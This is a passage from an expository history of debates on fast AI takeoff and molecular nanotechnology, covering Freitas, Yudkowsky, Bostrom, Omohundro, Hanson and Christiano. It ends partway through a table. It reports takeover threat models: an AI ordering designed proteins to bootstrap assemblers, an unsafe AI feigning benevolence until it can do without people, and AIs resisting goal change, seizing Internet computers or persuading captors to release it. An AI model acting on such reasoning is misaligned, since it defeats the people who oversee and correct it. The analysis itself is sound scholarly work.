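Occasional failures matter much less. Suppose half of all copying attempts fail but leave the parent machine unharmed. The population then grows by half in each cycle instead of doubling, and reaches 68 billion in seventeen hours instead of ten.

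The calculation starts with one working machine and doesn't include the time needed to build it. It also ends with a large number of microscopic machines, which are not yet a factory. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* divides the remaining work into stages. Fabricators turn molecules into parts, other equipment combines the parts into tiny systems, and these systems must then join to form a product. Drexler proposed doing this by convergent assembly, in which small machines build blocks, larger machines put the blocks together, and so on upwards. He estimated that if each level combines a thousand pieces, only ten levels separate molecules from a car.

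*Nanosystems* describes a desktop system that weighs about a kilogram and can produce its own mass in about an hour, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. If each new system also made more systems, a single one could multiply into about a million tonnes of them in thirty hours, provided there were enough materials and energy.

### Energy, heat and scarce elements

Freitas (2000), a research scientist at the Texas nanotechnology company Zyvex, worked out the physical limits on self-copying machines in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. He was writing about "gray goo", the danger that runaway replicators would turn all living things into copies of themselves, and had no particular interest in AI. But an AI that used self-copying machines would face the same limits.

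Freitas thought a very simple replicator of about 70 million atoms could copy itself in roughly 100 seconds. He thought a copying time of one second was probably unachievable, because the replicator's arms would give off much more heat and make more errors if they moved faster. If nothing else slowed them down, the descendants of a single 100-second replicator could convert the whole biosphere in a little over two hours.

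Heat would slow them down long before that. Rearranging strong chemical bonds releases energy, and Freitas adopted Drexler's estimate of about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product for designs that make no special effort to save energy. At this rate the desktop system would give off 28 kilowatts of heat, as much as ten electric kettles. After thirty hours of doubling, its descendants would give off about 30 terawatts, roughly three times what Freitas's figures imply for all human power generation. Sunlight would be a slow substitute for power stations. Freitas estimated that a square metre of ground receives at most ten megajoules in an eight-hour day, enough to make a hundred grams of product.

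Freitas calculated how waste heat would limit replicators spreading across the Earth. In one case, they let the average surface temperature rise to 27 degrees Celsius. Ignoring the time they need to spread, a single machine would multiply into fifty million tonnes of replicators in less than three hours, after about 95 doublings. Their waste heat would then equal almost a third of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and they would have to slow down to avoid overheating it. The last seventeen doublings would take about seven months. If they warmed the Earth by only four degrees, they would need about twenty months.

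Gathering raw materials would cause a further delay. The designs of the time contained far more sulphur than living things do, and Freitas estimated that replicators might take up to 41 times as long to copy themselves because they had to collect enough of it. He thought a careful choice of materials could probably avoid most of the trouble with other scarce elements, such as nitrogen and phosphorus.

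Freitas concluded that people who kept watch would have time to detect the replicators and respond. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, welcomed the numbers but thought the conclusion misleading. The estimate of seven months depends on a figure of 100 megajoules, and by Freitas's own account plants need only 38 to fix a kilogram of carbon. If the replicators used ten, the time would fall to about three weeks. Drexler thought that even 0.1 megajoules was possible in theory, though Freitas pointed out that nobody had a design that came close. Finney also objected that detecting the replicators would not be enough to stop them. Freitas's proposed defenders would inspect nearly every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year, which would require machines far more sophisticated than the replicators.

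Freitas's global heat limit would constrain an AI even less, because the AI would not need to convert the biosphere. The limit has little effect until there are tens of millions of tonnes of machines, and a far smaller quantity could count as rapid infrastructure. The AI would still have to power its factory and remove the heat, and a factory that doubled every hour would soon outgrow any ordinary electricity supply. These limits rule out some of the wilder extrapolations from Drexler's arithmetic, but they allow growth much faster than that of any existing industry.

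### The route through proteins

An AI would still need a first machine to copy. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky gave an example of how it might get one. The final version, Yudkowsky (2008), appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković.

In the example, the AI first learns to predict how proteins fold, well enough to design new ones for particular jobs. It orders the molecules it has designed from commercial laboratories over the Internet. It uses them as primitive tools to build better tools, and so on until it has molecular nanotechnology. The idea of starting with designed proteins goes back to Drexler's 1981 paper, but Yudkowsky replaced the engineers with a superintelligence.

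Yudkowsky guessed that the process might take about a week from the time the AI could solve the folding problem. A week gives a mind running a million times faster than a human one some 19,000 years to think, so nearly all the delay would come from laboratories and couriers. He presented the scenario as something he had merely imagined. It depends on a series of assumptions:

| Stage | What has to be true |
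|---|---|
| Designing the proteins | The AI can predict how new proteins fold and how they behave together, with little or no laboratory testing. |
| Ordering them | The AI has money and Internet access, a laboratory accepts the order and fills it correctly, and somebody handles the delivery. |
| Making the first tools | The molecules work together as planned after very few attempts. |
| Building better tools | Each set of tools can make a more capable one, all the way from soft proteins to rigid machines that place atoms. |
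| Growing | Energy and materials keep up, and nobody interferes. |

AI systems such as DeepMind's AlphaFold have since become good at predicting the shapes of proteins, which meets part of the first assumption. The estimate of a week depends much more on the third and fourth rows, because they determine how many times the AI has to order something, test it and try again. If each round takes a week and the AI needs a hundred rounds in succession, the process will take nearly two years, however fast the AI thinks.

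Each added assumption also makes the whole route less likely to work. If each of the five stages had an 80 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole route would work about one time in three. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would not depend on one route. He compared it to an intruder who combines several small weaknesses in a computer system to gain complete control, and who tries another combination if one fails. He wrote that he was not smart enough to know the best route, and that he might find a better one if he had thousands of years to think.

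This is a good reply to a critic who rejects the whole conclusion because of one weak stage. It does less to answer a critic who thinks that all such routes have the same weakness. On any route, the AI must predict how matter will behave in new arrangements without years of trial and error. If that is impossible, every route will be slow, and having many of them does not help.

### Bostrom on which technology would come first

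In a 1998 comment on Vinge's ideas, Bostrom called it an open question whether superintelligence or nanotechnology would arrive first, and wrote that either would fairly soon lead to the other. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. Nanotechnology would make it easy to build hardware more powerful than the human brain. Programmers could then try to create an intelligence on this hardware with methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms, and he thought they might succeed in as little as a few years. If the software proved too hard, people might instead scan outstanding human brains into computers and run them at high speed.

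He made a better case for the path from nanotechnology to superintelligence than for the reverse path, which the fast takeoff scenario depends on. He described a mechanism for the first path, suggested a rough time and offered an alternative in case the software failed. On getting from superintelligence to nanotechnology, he wrote only that it seemed a superintelligence should be able to manage it.

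Bostrom also considered nanotechnology and superintelligence separately. With nanotechnology alone, he expected very fast progress by the standards of the day, but no Singularity. People would still have to design every complex machine and medical instrument, and it would presumably take several years before they made most things with nanotechnology. With superintelligence alone, the Earth would not become a giant computer within a few days, but important features of the world could still change radically in a very short time, especially if those features include thoughts and experiences.

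His two cases help explain why combining superintelligence with assemblers seemed so explosive. A society with assemblers but only human engineers would run short of designs, while a superintelligence without assemblers would have no quick way to build the many designs it produced. A superintelligent AI with assemblers could produce plenty of designs and build them quickly.

In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky estimated that nanotechnology could probably produce a desktop computer with more processing power than all living human brains combined. He feared that such computers would make it easier to build an AI but no easier to build a Friendly one, so he greatly preferred that Friendly AI come before nanotechnology.

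### Relying on someone else's physics

Very few people could check this whole argument. A reader needed to know programming and cognitive science to judge whether an AI could redesign itself, and physics, chemistry and mechanical engineering to judge whether assemblers would work. Yudkowsky admitted in 1998 that his claims about assemblers relied on Drexler, who "has a Ph.D. in nanotechnology and understands all the molecular physics". He also observed that the technical experts each seemed to think their own discipline would not fail.

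Yudkowsky and Drexler each vouched for the other's work, which was outside his own field. *Creating Friendly AI* opens with an endorsement from Drexler, who credited the Singularity Institute with starting to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future". Yudkowsky also told Hanson that many others agreed with him, including Drexler and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Hanson asked whether they all meant the same thing, and why he could find no coherent published analysis in favour of explosive growth if so many people believed in it.

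A claim that needs two things to be true is usually less likely than either of them, and never more likely than the less likely one. If AI and nanotechnology each had an independent 70 per cent chance of working as their advocates hoped, the chance that both would work was about 50 per cent. The advocates' confidence was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because people who doubt that a technology will work rarely spend their careers on it.

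Even two perfectly reliable experts would not have addressed timing. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes Drexler's description of his own method, which Drexler called exploratory engineering. It covers "the timeless implications of known physical law" rather than the time-dependent consequences of human actions, so it gives no date for the first assembler.

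Yudkowsky still needed a time for his forecast, and he based the range of one hour to one year on what he called "my amateur's grasp of fast infrastructures". Drexler could tell him how quickly an assembler would copy itself, and Yudkowsky had his own views on how quickly an AI would learn to think. But neither man could work out from his own field how quickly a superintelligence could get from a design on a computer to the first working assembler.

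## Why this outcome came to be seen as a loss of control

In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky saw an AI of overwhelming power as humanity's best hope of survival. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race and a self-improving AI as the way to prevent that. He defined success as the existence of at least one greater-than-human mind "with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step into the future". By 2008 he was warning about an AI with much the same abilities, because he no longer assumed it would use them well.

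### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky chose his deadline by estimating when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current rate. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2012, then moved the date to 2010 or earlier because of reported breakthroughs and large new investments. He put AI at 2020 and copying human brains into computers at 2040. To meet the deadline, AI had to arrive about ten years early. He thought a deliberate effort could achieve this because AI research was easy to invest in, while brain copying was too far behind to catch up. He set a target of 2010 but preferred 2005.

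He feared war more than runaway replicators. He pictured powerful organisations developing military nanotechnology as fast as they could, keeping it from everyone else, and using it at once for blackmail or attack. He thought nanotechnological weapons would lack the built-in limits of nuclear weapons that made war less likely. But he found it hard to picture the course of events in detail, because he could not find an account of what nanotechnology would be able to do at each stage or how long each stage would take. Nobody had a timetable for nanotechnology, which left the same gap in his case for hurrying as in his case that a superintelligence would soon have assemblers.

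If nanotechnology came first anyway, he wanted survival stations in space to preserve part of humanity. He also proposed designing a crude seed AI in advance, ready to run on molecular computers as soon as they existed. The computers' enormous speed might make up for the AI's poor design, much as Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining far more moves.

Given this urgency, Yudkowsky wrote, people were in no position "to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". Some of his readers preferred to start from a copied human brain because they thought it might turn out kinder than an AI. He doubted that it mattered whether a mind began as a baby human or a baby AI. Even if it did matter, he argued, sabotaging AI research would make both routes less likely and a nanotechnological war more likely.

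He also regarded government control as an obstacle. He thought supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI and evade any rules that passed. They should, in his view, be prepared to move the project to Australia or even China, and to continue anonymously if a country banned it outright.

### From any superintelligence to a Friendly one

After founding the Singularity Institute in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note to the plan saying that much of it was obsolete. He gave technical reasons, saying he now thought a small private team might be able to build a seed AI without first creating a whole AI industry. By then he was also working on a question the plan had passed over, which was what to do when computers become far smarter than people. *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001), an April report in *Wired*, said that Yudkowsky, then 21, had spent eight months writing about this question.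 The result was *Creating Friendly AI*.

In that book-length text, Yudkowsky treated good behaviour as something programmers would have to design. He wrote that failure could do unlimited harm, just as success could do unlimited good. As a precaution, he wanted designers to assume that the first version had to pass human level without a single unrecoverable error. But he still wanted the AI to become immensely powerful. If it was Friendly, he saw no good reason why it should not "race at maximum speed to superintelligence" and acquire as much physical power as it could. He thought people feared power because evolution had given humans a tendency to abuse it, and that a designed mind need not have that tendency.

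He even argued that one AI should stand above all the others. He imagined each new superintelligence ruling its own community, with people free to choose which to join. Most of these AIs would be good, but sooner or later one would be an aggressor and absorb everyone whose defences failed. If each AI had a one per cent chance of being an aggressor, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one among the first hundred. If defences were perfect, nobody could rescue people from a community whose ruler tortured them.

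Yudkowsky's answer to both problems was the "Sysop Scenario", named after the system operator of a computer network. A single Friendly AI would act as the operating system of the solar system. It would let people do as they liked but prevent them from harming one another. This would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Yudkowsky left the final choice to the AI, which might find that his reasons for wanting a single ruler were mistaken.

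In 2001 Yudkowsky was willing to hand over human control deliberately, provided that the AI receiving it cared about people. He thought the handover would be a disaster only if the AI did not care about people and humans had no way to take control back.

By the time Yudkowsky wrote his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an AI with the wrong goals had become one of the main dangers he wrote about. The Institute's public message had shifted too. Reason (2007), reporting on a conference the Institute organised, gave the Institute's chief goal as making sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. Yudkowsky later disowned his early documents, telling readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In essays from 2008, he explained that he had once expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to discover what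 was right and then do it. The race of 1999 made sense on that assumption, since any superintelligence would be a good one.

### Why physical power would end bargaining

People can influence a powerful organisation partly because it needs them. A company needs staff, customers, suppliers, and courts to enforce its contracts. An AI that runs on ordinary computers also needs people to supply its electricity, replace its hardware and carry out its physical work, and those people can ask for something in return or stop helping.

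An AI with assemblers could produce its own power, computers and machines, so it would no longer need to trade with people for them. Laws would have little effect unless somebody could still punish the AI for breaking them. An off switch would work only if people could reach all the hardware the AI ran on, including any it had built.

A sufficiently powerful AI could gain more by taking what people have than by trading with them. Economists expect trade even between very unequal partners because of comparative advantage, which means that someone who is better at everything can still gain by concentrating on what they do best and buying the rest. But this reasoning compares trade with having no dealings at all, not with seizure. Suppose the people living on a piece of land could sell the AI one unit of goods a year, while its own machines could make a thousand units on the same land. Trade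 would earn the AI at most one unit a year, and seizing the land would earn it a thousand. The AI would have a reason not to seize the land if it cared about people or feared retaliation, but comparative advantage alone doesn't provide one.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom wrote that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival. It could bring about almost any outcome and defeat any attempt to stop it by killing its opponents, persuading them or blocking their efforts. He expected it to develop molecular manufacturing, and with it weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. He thought AI might go from human level to this position in days. He also didn't think people could rely on keeping it confined, since it might persuade them to release it.

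Yudkowsky had earlier presented the same independence as a benefit. When some people worried that only the rich could afford the Singularity, he answered that a Friendly superintelligence with nanotechnology "doesn't care how many green pieces of paper you own". He imagined it offering every living person a six-billionth share of the solar system. But the same independence in an unfriendly AI would mean that nobody could buy protection from it.

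The argument applies only once the AI can do without people, because until then they can refuse to help it or switch it off if they recognise the danger. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it became powerful, since people would destroy it if it revealed its aims too soon. If it did, its good behaviour while it depended on people would be poor evidence of how it would behave afterwards. A fast route to nanotechnology would leave people less time to discover the deception.

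### How a harmless goal could kill everyone

Bostrom and Yudkowsky described the danger of an AI that pursues a goal other than harming people and gives human life no weight. An AI that does not need people has no obvious reason to set out to hurt them. Human tyrants want status or revenge, but a programmer would have no cause to give an AI either desire.

In Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. A year later, Bostrom used the now-famous example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. Neither AI misunderstands its instructions or hates anyone. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2008 chapter that an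 AI might neither love nor hate people, but could use their atoms for something else.

These examples would be easy to dismiss if only a few strange goals had such results. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that the problem was much more general. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. He called these tendencies drives. They follow from having a goal at all, as the paperclip AI illustrates:

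- It makes more paperclips if it is better at planning, so it has a reason to improve itself.
- It makes fewer if somebody destroys it, so it has a reason to protect itself.
- It makes fewer if somebody gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to keep the one it has.
- It makes more with more matter and energy, so it has a reason to acquire them and use them efficiently.

An AI with almost any other goal, such as proving theorems or curing diseases, would also do better with more computers and more energy. In 2001 Yudkowsky had rejected the worry that an AI would have a human appetite for power. This argument gives a different reason to worry, because an AI without that appetite can still acquire power as a means to something else. Yudkowsky and colleagues adopted this reasoning and gave the example of an AI that harvests all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy because it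 has a better use for that energy than keeping people alive.

LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions two exceptions: an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and a weaker AI that destroys itself so that a stronger one with the same goal can take over. Omohundro also discussed systems that would want to change their own goals. A more basic limitation is that the argument assumes an AI that consistently chooses whatever best serves its goal. A system that stops when it has done enough, or follows rules without weighing their results, would have less reason to behave this way. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to become more like consistent goal-seekers over time, but this is a further claim about how they would develop.

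Even an AI with all these drives would not always attack people. If it needed their labour, protecting them would serve its goal. If resisting them was likely to fail, it would do better to cooperate. The paperclip disaster requires both that the AI has a reason to take resources from people, which Omohundro's argument explains, and that nothing need stop it, which the argument about physical power explains.

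### Whether people could correct a mistake

Engineers ordinarily fix a faulty machine after they see what it does wrong. Bostrom explained why this might fail with a superintelligence. If its top goal is X, changing itself to pursue Y instead would make it achieve less of X, so the change is a bad idea judged by its current goal. He compared a friendly AI to a true friend, who would not want to become somebody who wishes you harm.

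Bostrom found this reassuring because an AI that started friendly would not deliberately stop being friendly. He recommended building a superintelligence with one clear top goal so that the argument would apply. But an AI with a bad goal would keep it for the same reason. His paperclip AI would resist "with all its might" any attempt to change its aim. The design he recommended would preserve a programmer's mistake just as well, so the first attempt had to succeed.

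Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would help people correct it. Its programmers would teach it to regard its current goals as an imperfect version of what they had meant, and to treat their statements as evidence of how the two differed. It could then accept a correction because the correction served its goal better. He wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He rejected safeguards that merely restrained an unwilling AI, because past a certain level of ability it would notice the restraint and see it as an obstacle.

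He applied the idea to an AI that began a hard takeoff before its programmers were ready. A counter would record how many improvements the AI had made since they last checked it. At 50,000, the AI would judge further growth slightly undesirable, stop improving itself and call them. If it reached 51,000 anyway, it would judge further growth highly undesirable and shut down until they arrived. A young AI would also have an ordinary automatic shutdown at 51,050. The first two stages would work because the AI accepted that unsupervised growth might damage its Friendliness, but the automatic shutdown would work only on an AI too simple to find it and object to it.

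Yudkowsky said that such a system gave a project a "nonzero chance" of handling a hard takeoff safely, even if the project did nothing else. The counter gives programmers something definite to build, but it measures only the number of changes, and one important change could matter more than thousands of trivial ones. Under this scheme, the programmers must also teach the AI that they are a better guide than its own judgement, before anyone can test whether it will act on that belief when it is far more intelligent than they are.

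### Guidelines and relinquishment

The best known alternative was relinquishment, which Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed in *Wired* in April 2000. He argued that people should give up developing certain technologies, including robotics and nanotechnology, because they were too dangerous. The Foresight Institute proposed milder guidelines for nanotechnology, which would let development continue under technical safeguards. One guideline was that if a self-copying device carried instructions for making itself, its designers should encrypt them. A copying error would then scramble all the instructions, so the copies could not mutate and evolve.

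Bostrom thought that such measures could make accidents very unlikely. Designers could also avoid self-copying, keep machines in sealed containers, or make them depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. But he ranked accidents with nanotechnology only sixth in his rough list of ways intelligent life might suddenly die out. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, and both an attacker and an unfriendly superintelligence that designed its own machines would ignore the guidelines.

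Relinquishment would cover attackers and AIs too, if it worked, but Yudkowsky considered it practically impossible. He argued that the "we" who Joy said must give things up did not exist, because a humanity that could unite to abandon AI could more easily unite to end world hunger. Even if most countries banned AI research, computers would keep getting faster, putting AI within reach of governments that ignored the ban, then of small groups, and eventually of a lone programmer. In his view, the ban would delay AI for a few years and ensure that the first people to build it were those least inclined to take precautions. He would believe in a worldwide halt to computing progress only after seeing a worldwide surrender of nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

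Yudkowsky thought people found relinquishment attractive because they judge risks badly when every option is frightening. They might prefer a 5 per cent chance of escaping all danger and a 95 per cent chance of facing one that kills everyone nine times in ten to the certainty of facing one that kills everyone two times in ten. The first choice ends in extinction about 86 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. Yudkowsky made up these figures for illustration, and somebody who thought building AI was the more dangerous choice could use the same calculation to defend a ban.

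The argument against a ban depends mostly on the claim that anyone with a cheap, ordinary computer can eventually build AI. If that is true, no ban can last, but if AI requires rare chips and enormous buildings, governments can inspect them. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues gave a simpler reason to doubt that a restrictive treaty would hold, which applies whatever hardware AI requires. They argued that AI would bring such large benefits and competitive advantages that countries would be tempted to break the treaty.

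### The case against regulation and Hibbard's reply

Yudkowsky also opposed allowing AI research on the condition that it be safe, though he believed that safety was a matter of survival. He mainly worried that politicians would choose the wrong rules. Nearly every proposal he had heard called for some "unbreakable" command like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought that such rules appealed to people who imagined AIs as rebellious slaves. Lawmakers might see the features that let an AI accept correction as loopholes and ban them.

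He also doubted that inspectors could check compliance with the right rules. They could confirm that a nanotechnology company had encrypted its blueprints, but could not easily confirm that an AI had understood what its programmers meant. He compared a Friendliness law to a law requiring programmers to write well-organised code. Programmers who understood the idea would write such code anyway, and the rest would write code that only looked organised.

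A review board of experts would do some good if at least one leading project knew less than the board, but it would also impose its views on projects that knew more. Yudkowsky preferred to trust that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, and that they would be the most likely to handle Friendliness well. This is a weak point in his case, because researchers can be brilliant at making AI more capable and careless about safety, and a project may be ahead because it has more money or takes fewer precautions.

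Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, attacked this trust in 2003. He thought the Institute's basic mistake was to dismiss politics, because that left the public relying on the good intentions of whoever built the AI. He wanted democratic governments to regulate it. In his own design, simple machines would learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and more intelligent machines would take that happiness as their basic source of reward.

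Yudkowsky concentrated on the AI's design, and replied that a superintelligence rewarded for smiling faces might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of them. Hibbard found this absurd, since a machine that powerful would recognise happiness better than people do and could easily tell a picture from a person. But an AI may know the difference and still pursue whatever its reward system counts as happiness. Yudkowsky had the better argument on this point, and it shows how hard it would be to write a good law. It leaves open Hibbard's question of who should check the people building the AI, which is more pressing because the goal is hard to get right.

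### Which technology should come first

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both wanted to influence the order in which technologies arrived. Yudkowsky's version, which he called selective support, was to decide which technology should come first and help it along. This approach does not need a majority or a law, because even a small contribution has some effect. The Singularity Institute had chosen Friendly AI and started a project to build it.

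Bostrom reached a similar conclusion by comparing the two orders in which the technologies could arrive. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can protect people from the misuse of nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people must survive it without that help and then face the risk from superintelligence. Suppose each technology, met without help, has a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity. The total risk is 20 per cent if superintelligence comes first but 36 per cent if nanotechnology does, because humanity must then survive two dangers in turn, with an 80 per cent chance each time. Bostrom therefore advised people to create superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

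Developing superintelligence quickly may mean developing it less carefully. In the example, if hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence from 20 to 40 per cent, it becomes safer to take more time over the AI and let nanotechnology come first. Bostrom's comparison also assumes that nanotechnology is coming soon. If it is a century away, spending a few more years on AI safety adds almost nothing to the danger from nanotechnology.

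Yudkowsky had two reasons to think that delay would not make AI safer. First, he worried that as computing power grew, more and more projects would be able to create an AI without understanding how to make it Friendly. He guessed that humanity might come through safely with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred. Second, he expected the work on Friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI, so a careful project would hardly fall behind a careless one.

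The second reason is more doubtful. Yudkowsky described the estimate as a prediction of his own theory, and nobody had built a Friendly AI to test it. If the safety work instead took as long as building the AI, a careful project would need a large lead or an agreement with its competitors to slow down. He had already rejected the most obvious ways of enforcing such an agreement.

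## The case for a slower and more widely shared takeoff

In 1998 Hanson mostly asked the advocates of a fast takeoff for evidence. By 2008 he had his own theory of why no single AI project would outrun the rest of the world. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in a long series of blog posts late that year, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their slang for a hard takeoff.

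Hanson expected AI to change the world. He had modelled an economy in which people scan human brains into computers and copy them like software, and concluded that world output might double within months. But he doubted that one team, or one AI, could make such gains alone and keep them from everyone else.

### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and uses each improved version to make the next. It keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. Tools have always helped people make better tools, he wrote, but bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. He counted no more than three such bursts in human history that had substantially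 changed the growth rate of the world economy.

The computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse, came closer to carrying out such a plan than anyone else Hanson knew of. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, e-mail and hypertext. Few people understood the potential of computers so early, and Engelbart had a skilled team working on his idea for years. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not even made the team much better at improving its tools.

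Hanson argued that a useful tool requires thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Suppose a product improves through a thousand changes of one per cent each. A firm that finds ten of them before anyone else is only about 10 per cent ahead, whereas a firm that makes a single discovery that triples the product's performance is far ahead at once.

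Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. A programmer with a mouse and a better text editor still has the same brain, while an AI that improves its own design changes the mind that does the next round of work. This difference is real, but we can't infer from it how many small insights the AI would need in each round.

### Why improvements leak

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. A lead grows if winning one round provides the resources to win the next. It shrinks if competitors supply one another, because one firm's success then benefits its suppliers, or if they can copy one another's work. Shared technical standards make copying easier, because one firm's ideas will fit another firm's products.

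Robin Hanson thought that major transitions had produced less unequal results over time because information leaked. The form of life from which all present organisms descend seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. Farming and industry had much less unequal results, because other people could learn the new methods. Hanson took this trend as a good sign for the future.

Yudkowsky agreed with all the factors on the list but added some that might favour an AI. An AI's output could quickly become part of the AI itself. Competing AIs might be designed so differently that they could copy little from one another. Engelbart was willing to share the mouse with fellow scientists, but projects with different values, racing for an enormous prize, would have more reason to keep secrets. The first AI might also take over all the poorly defended computers on the Internet and then defend them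 against later AIs.

Hanson accepted that small teams had sometimes suddenly gained disproportionate power, but he could not recall one that had done it by rapidly improving its own tools.

### Factories that need nobody else

Hanson applied the same reasoning to nanotechnology in a post called "Dreams of Autarky", which drew on an essay he wrote in 1999. Autarky means economic self-sufficiency. He thought futurists tended to imagine small units that could supply all their own needs, such as space colonies and Drexler's factories. Modern wealth depends on millions of specialised people and firms trading with one another. A machine that makes almost anything from simple chemicals would have to replace a large part of that network. Besides placing atoms precisely, it would have to handle quality control, waste and breakdowns without human help.

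A second post, "Whither Manufacturing?", questioned the assumption that better manufacturing technology must lead to small local factories. People had drawn this lesson from the personal computer, but Hanson pointed out that computing was already becoming less local again. Large plants often have lower costs per unit. The output of a plant that processes bulk materials depends on the volume of its equipment, while its cost depends more on the surface area, so cost rises roughly with the two-thirds power of output. A plant with eight times the output costs about four times as much, which halves the cost per unit. Local production makes sense only when savings on transport or greater variety outweigh this advantage.

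This is a good argument about which factories would win customers, but it is weaker against an AI that wants to be independent and might accept ten times the usual cost to avoid relying on people. The argument about specialised knowledge applies even to that AI. It would have to work out everything that thousands of suppliers know, or take it from them, and it would still need those suppliers to build its first machines.

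### What separates people from chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main counterexample to gradual progress was the human brain. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, a short time in evolution, but only humans build spacecraft. He took this as evidence that a small evolutionary change can produce a large jump in ability.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the best known defender of gradual takeoff after Hanson. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, so an ability such as engineering could appear suddenly in humans as a side effect. AI developers try to make every system as useful as possible, so he expected usefulness to rise more smoothly.

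Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) returned to this argument in an online conversation, where Yudkowsky replied that natural selection adds only a modest number of genes at a time. If so few changes could turn an ape into an animal capable of nuclear physics, he argued, then at least one small change to a mind's design has enormous consequences, and AI researchers might come across it too. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's answer, but its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

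Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the biology in a second conversation that month, with Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting. Cotra asked how much of Yudkowsky's view depended on the human brain having better "software" rather than just being larger. Yudkowsky agreed that if size explained most of the difference, the world would be very different and less dangerous. Increasing brain size would then bring predictable gains, like increasing any other resource.

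Christiano thought brain size was probably the main difference. Chimpanzees are already exceptionally clever, and brain size had been growing at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds. Yudkowsky objected that if size were enough, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, since a bigger brain would have taken a smaller share of their energy. Elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, but Christiano and Cotra replied that elephants seem to have fewer connections between neurons. Cotra asked for a calculation of how quickly evolution should have enlarged the brain if size mattered most. Yudkowsky had none ready, and without one, the speed of human evolution is compatible with either view.

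### Insight or accumulated knowledge

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed in 2008 about what would make an AI intelligent. Yudkowsky emphasised insights into how to design a mind, while Hanson emphasised content, the huge number of facts and skills a mind needs before it is much use. Hanson admired Cyc, the project Lenat started after Eurisko. Lenat had concluded that programs learn slowly because they know so little. His staff therefore entered common-sense knowledge by hand, hoping that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading.

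If intelligence is mostly content, a project cannot leap ahead by finding one clever idea, and it can buy or copy much of what it lacks. The language models of the 2020s partly matched what Hanson and Yudkowsky each expected. They need an enormous amount of content, but a fairly simple and general training method extracts it from text, so nobody has to enter it by hand. One model can then write code, translate and answer medical questions. That generality was closer to Yudkowsky's view, although he had expected much more careful design. In 2021 he told Christiano that events had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own views were, and he counted this as his own error.

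### Returns on thinking

After the debate, Yudkowsky tried to put both positions in the same terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The paper is about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking ability an AI gains when it uses its existing ability to obtain more computers, faster computers or better algorithms.

He illustrated the problem with the first nuclear reactor, which started up in Chicago in 1942. The reaction would grow if k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron eventually produced, was above one, and die out if k was below one. Enrico Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out with a delay, and the reaction could not grow without them. If k had been 1.0006 from the immediate neutrons alone, they would have doubled every tenth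 of a second, 1,200 times as fast. Similarly, the speed at which an AI improves itself depends on how long each round of redesign takes to produce gains, as well as on how large those gains are.

Yudkowsky used the reactor only as a simple starting point, and did not claim that minds behave like uranium. He described three possible cases:

| Return on reinvested thinking | Reason to expect it | Result |
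|---|---|---|
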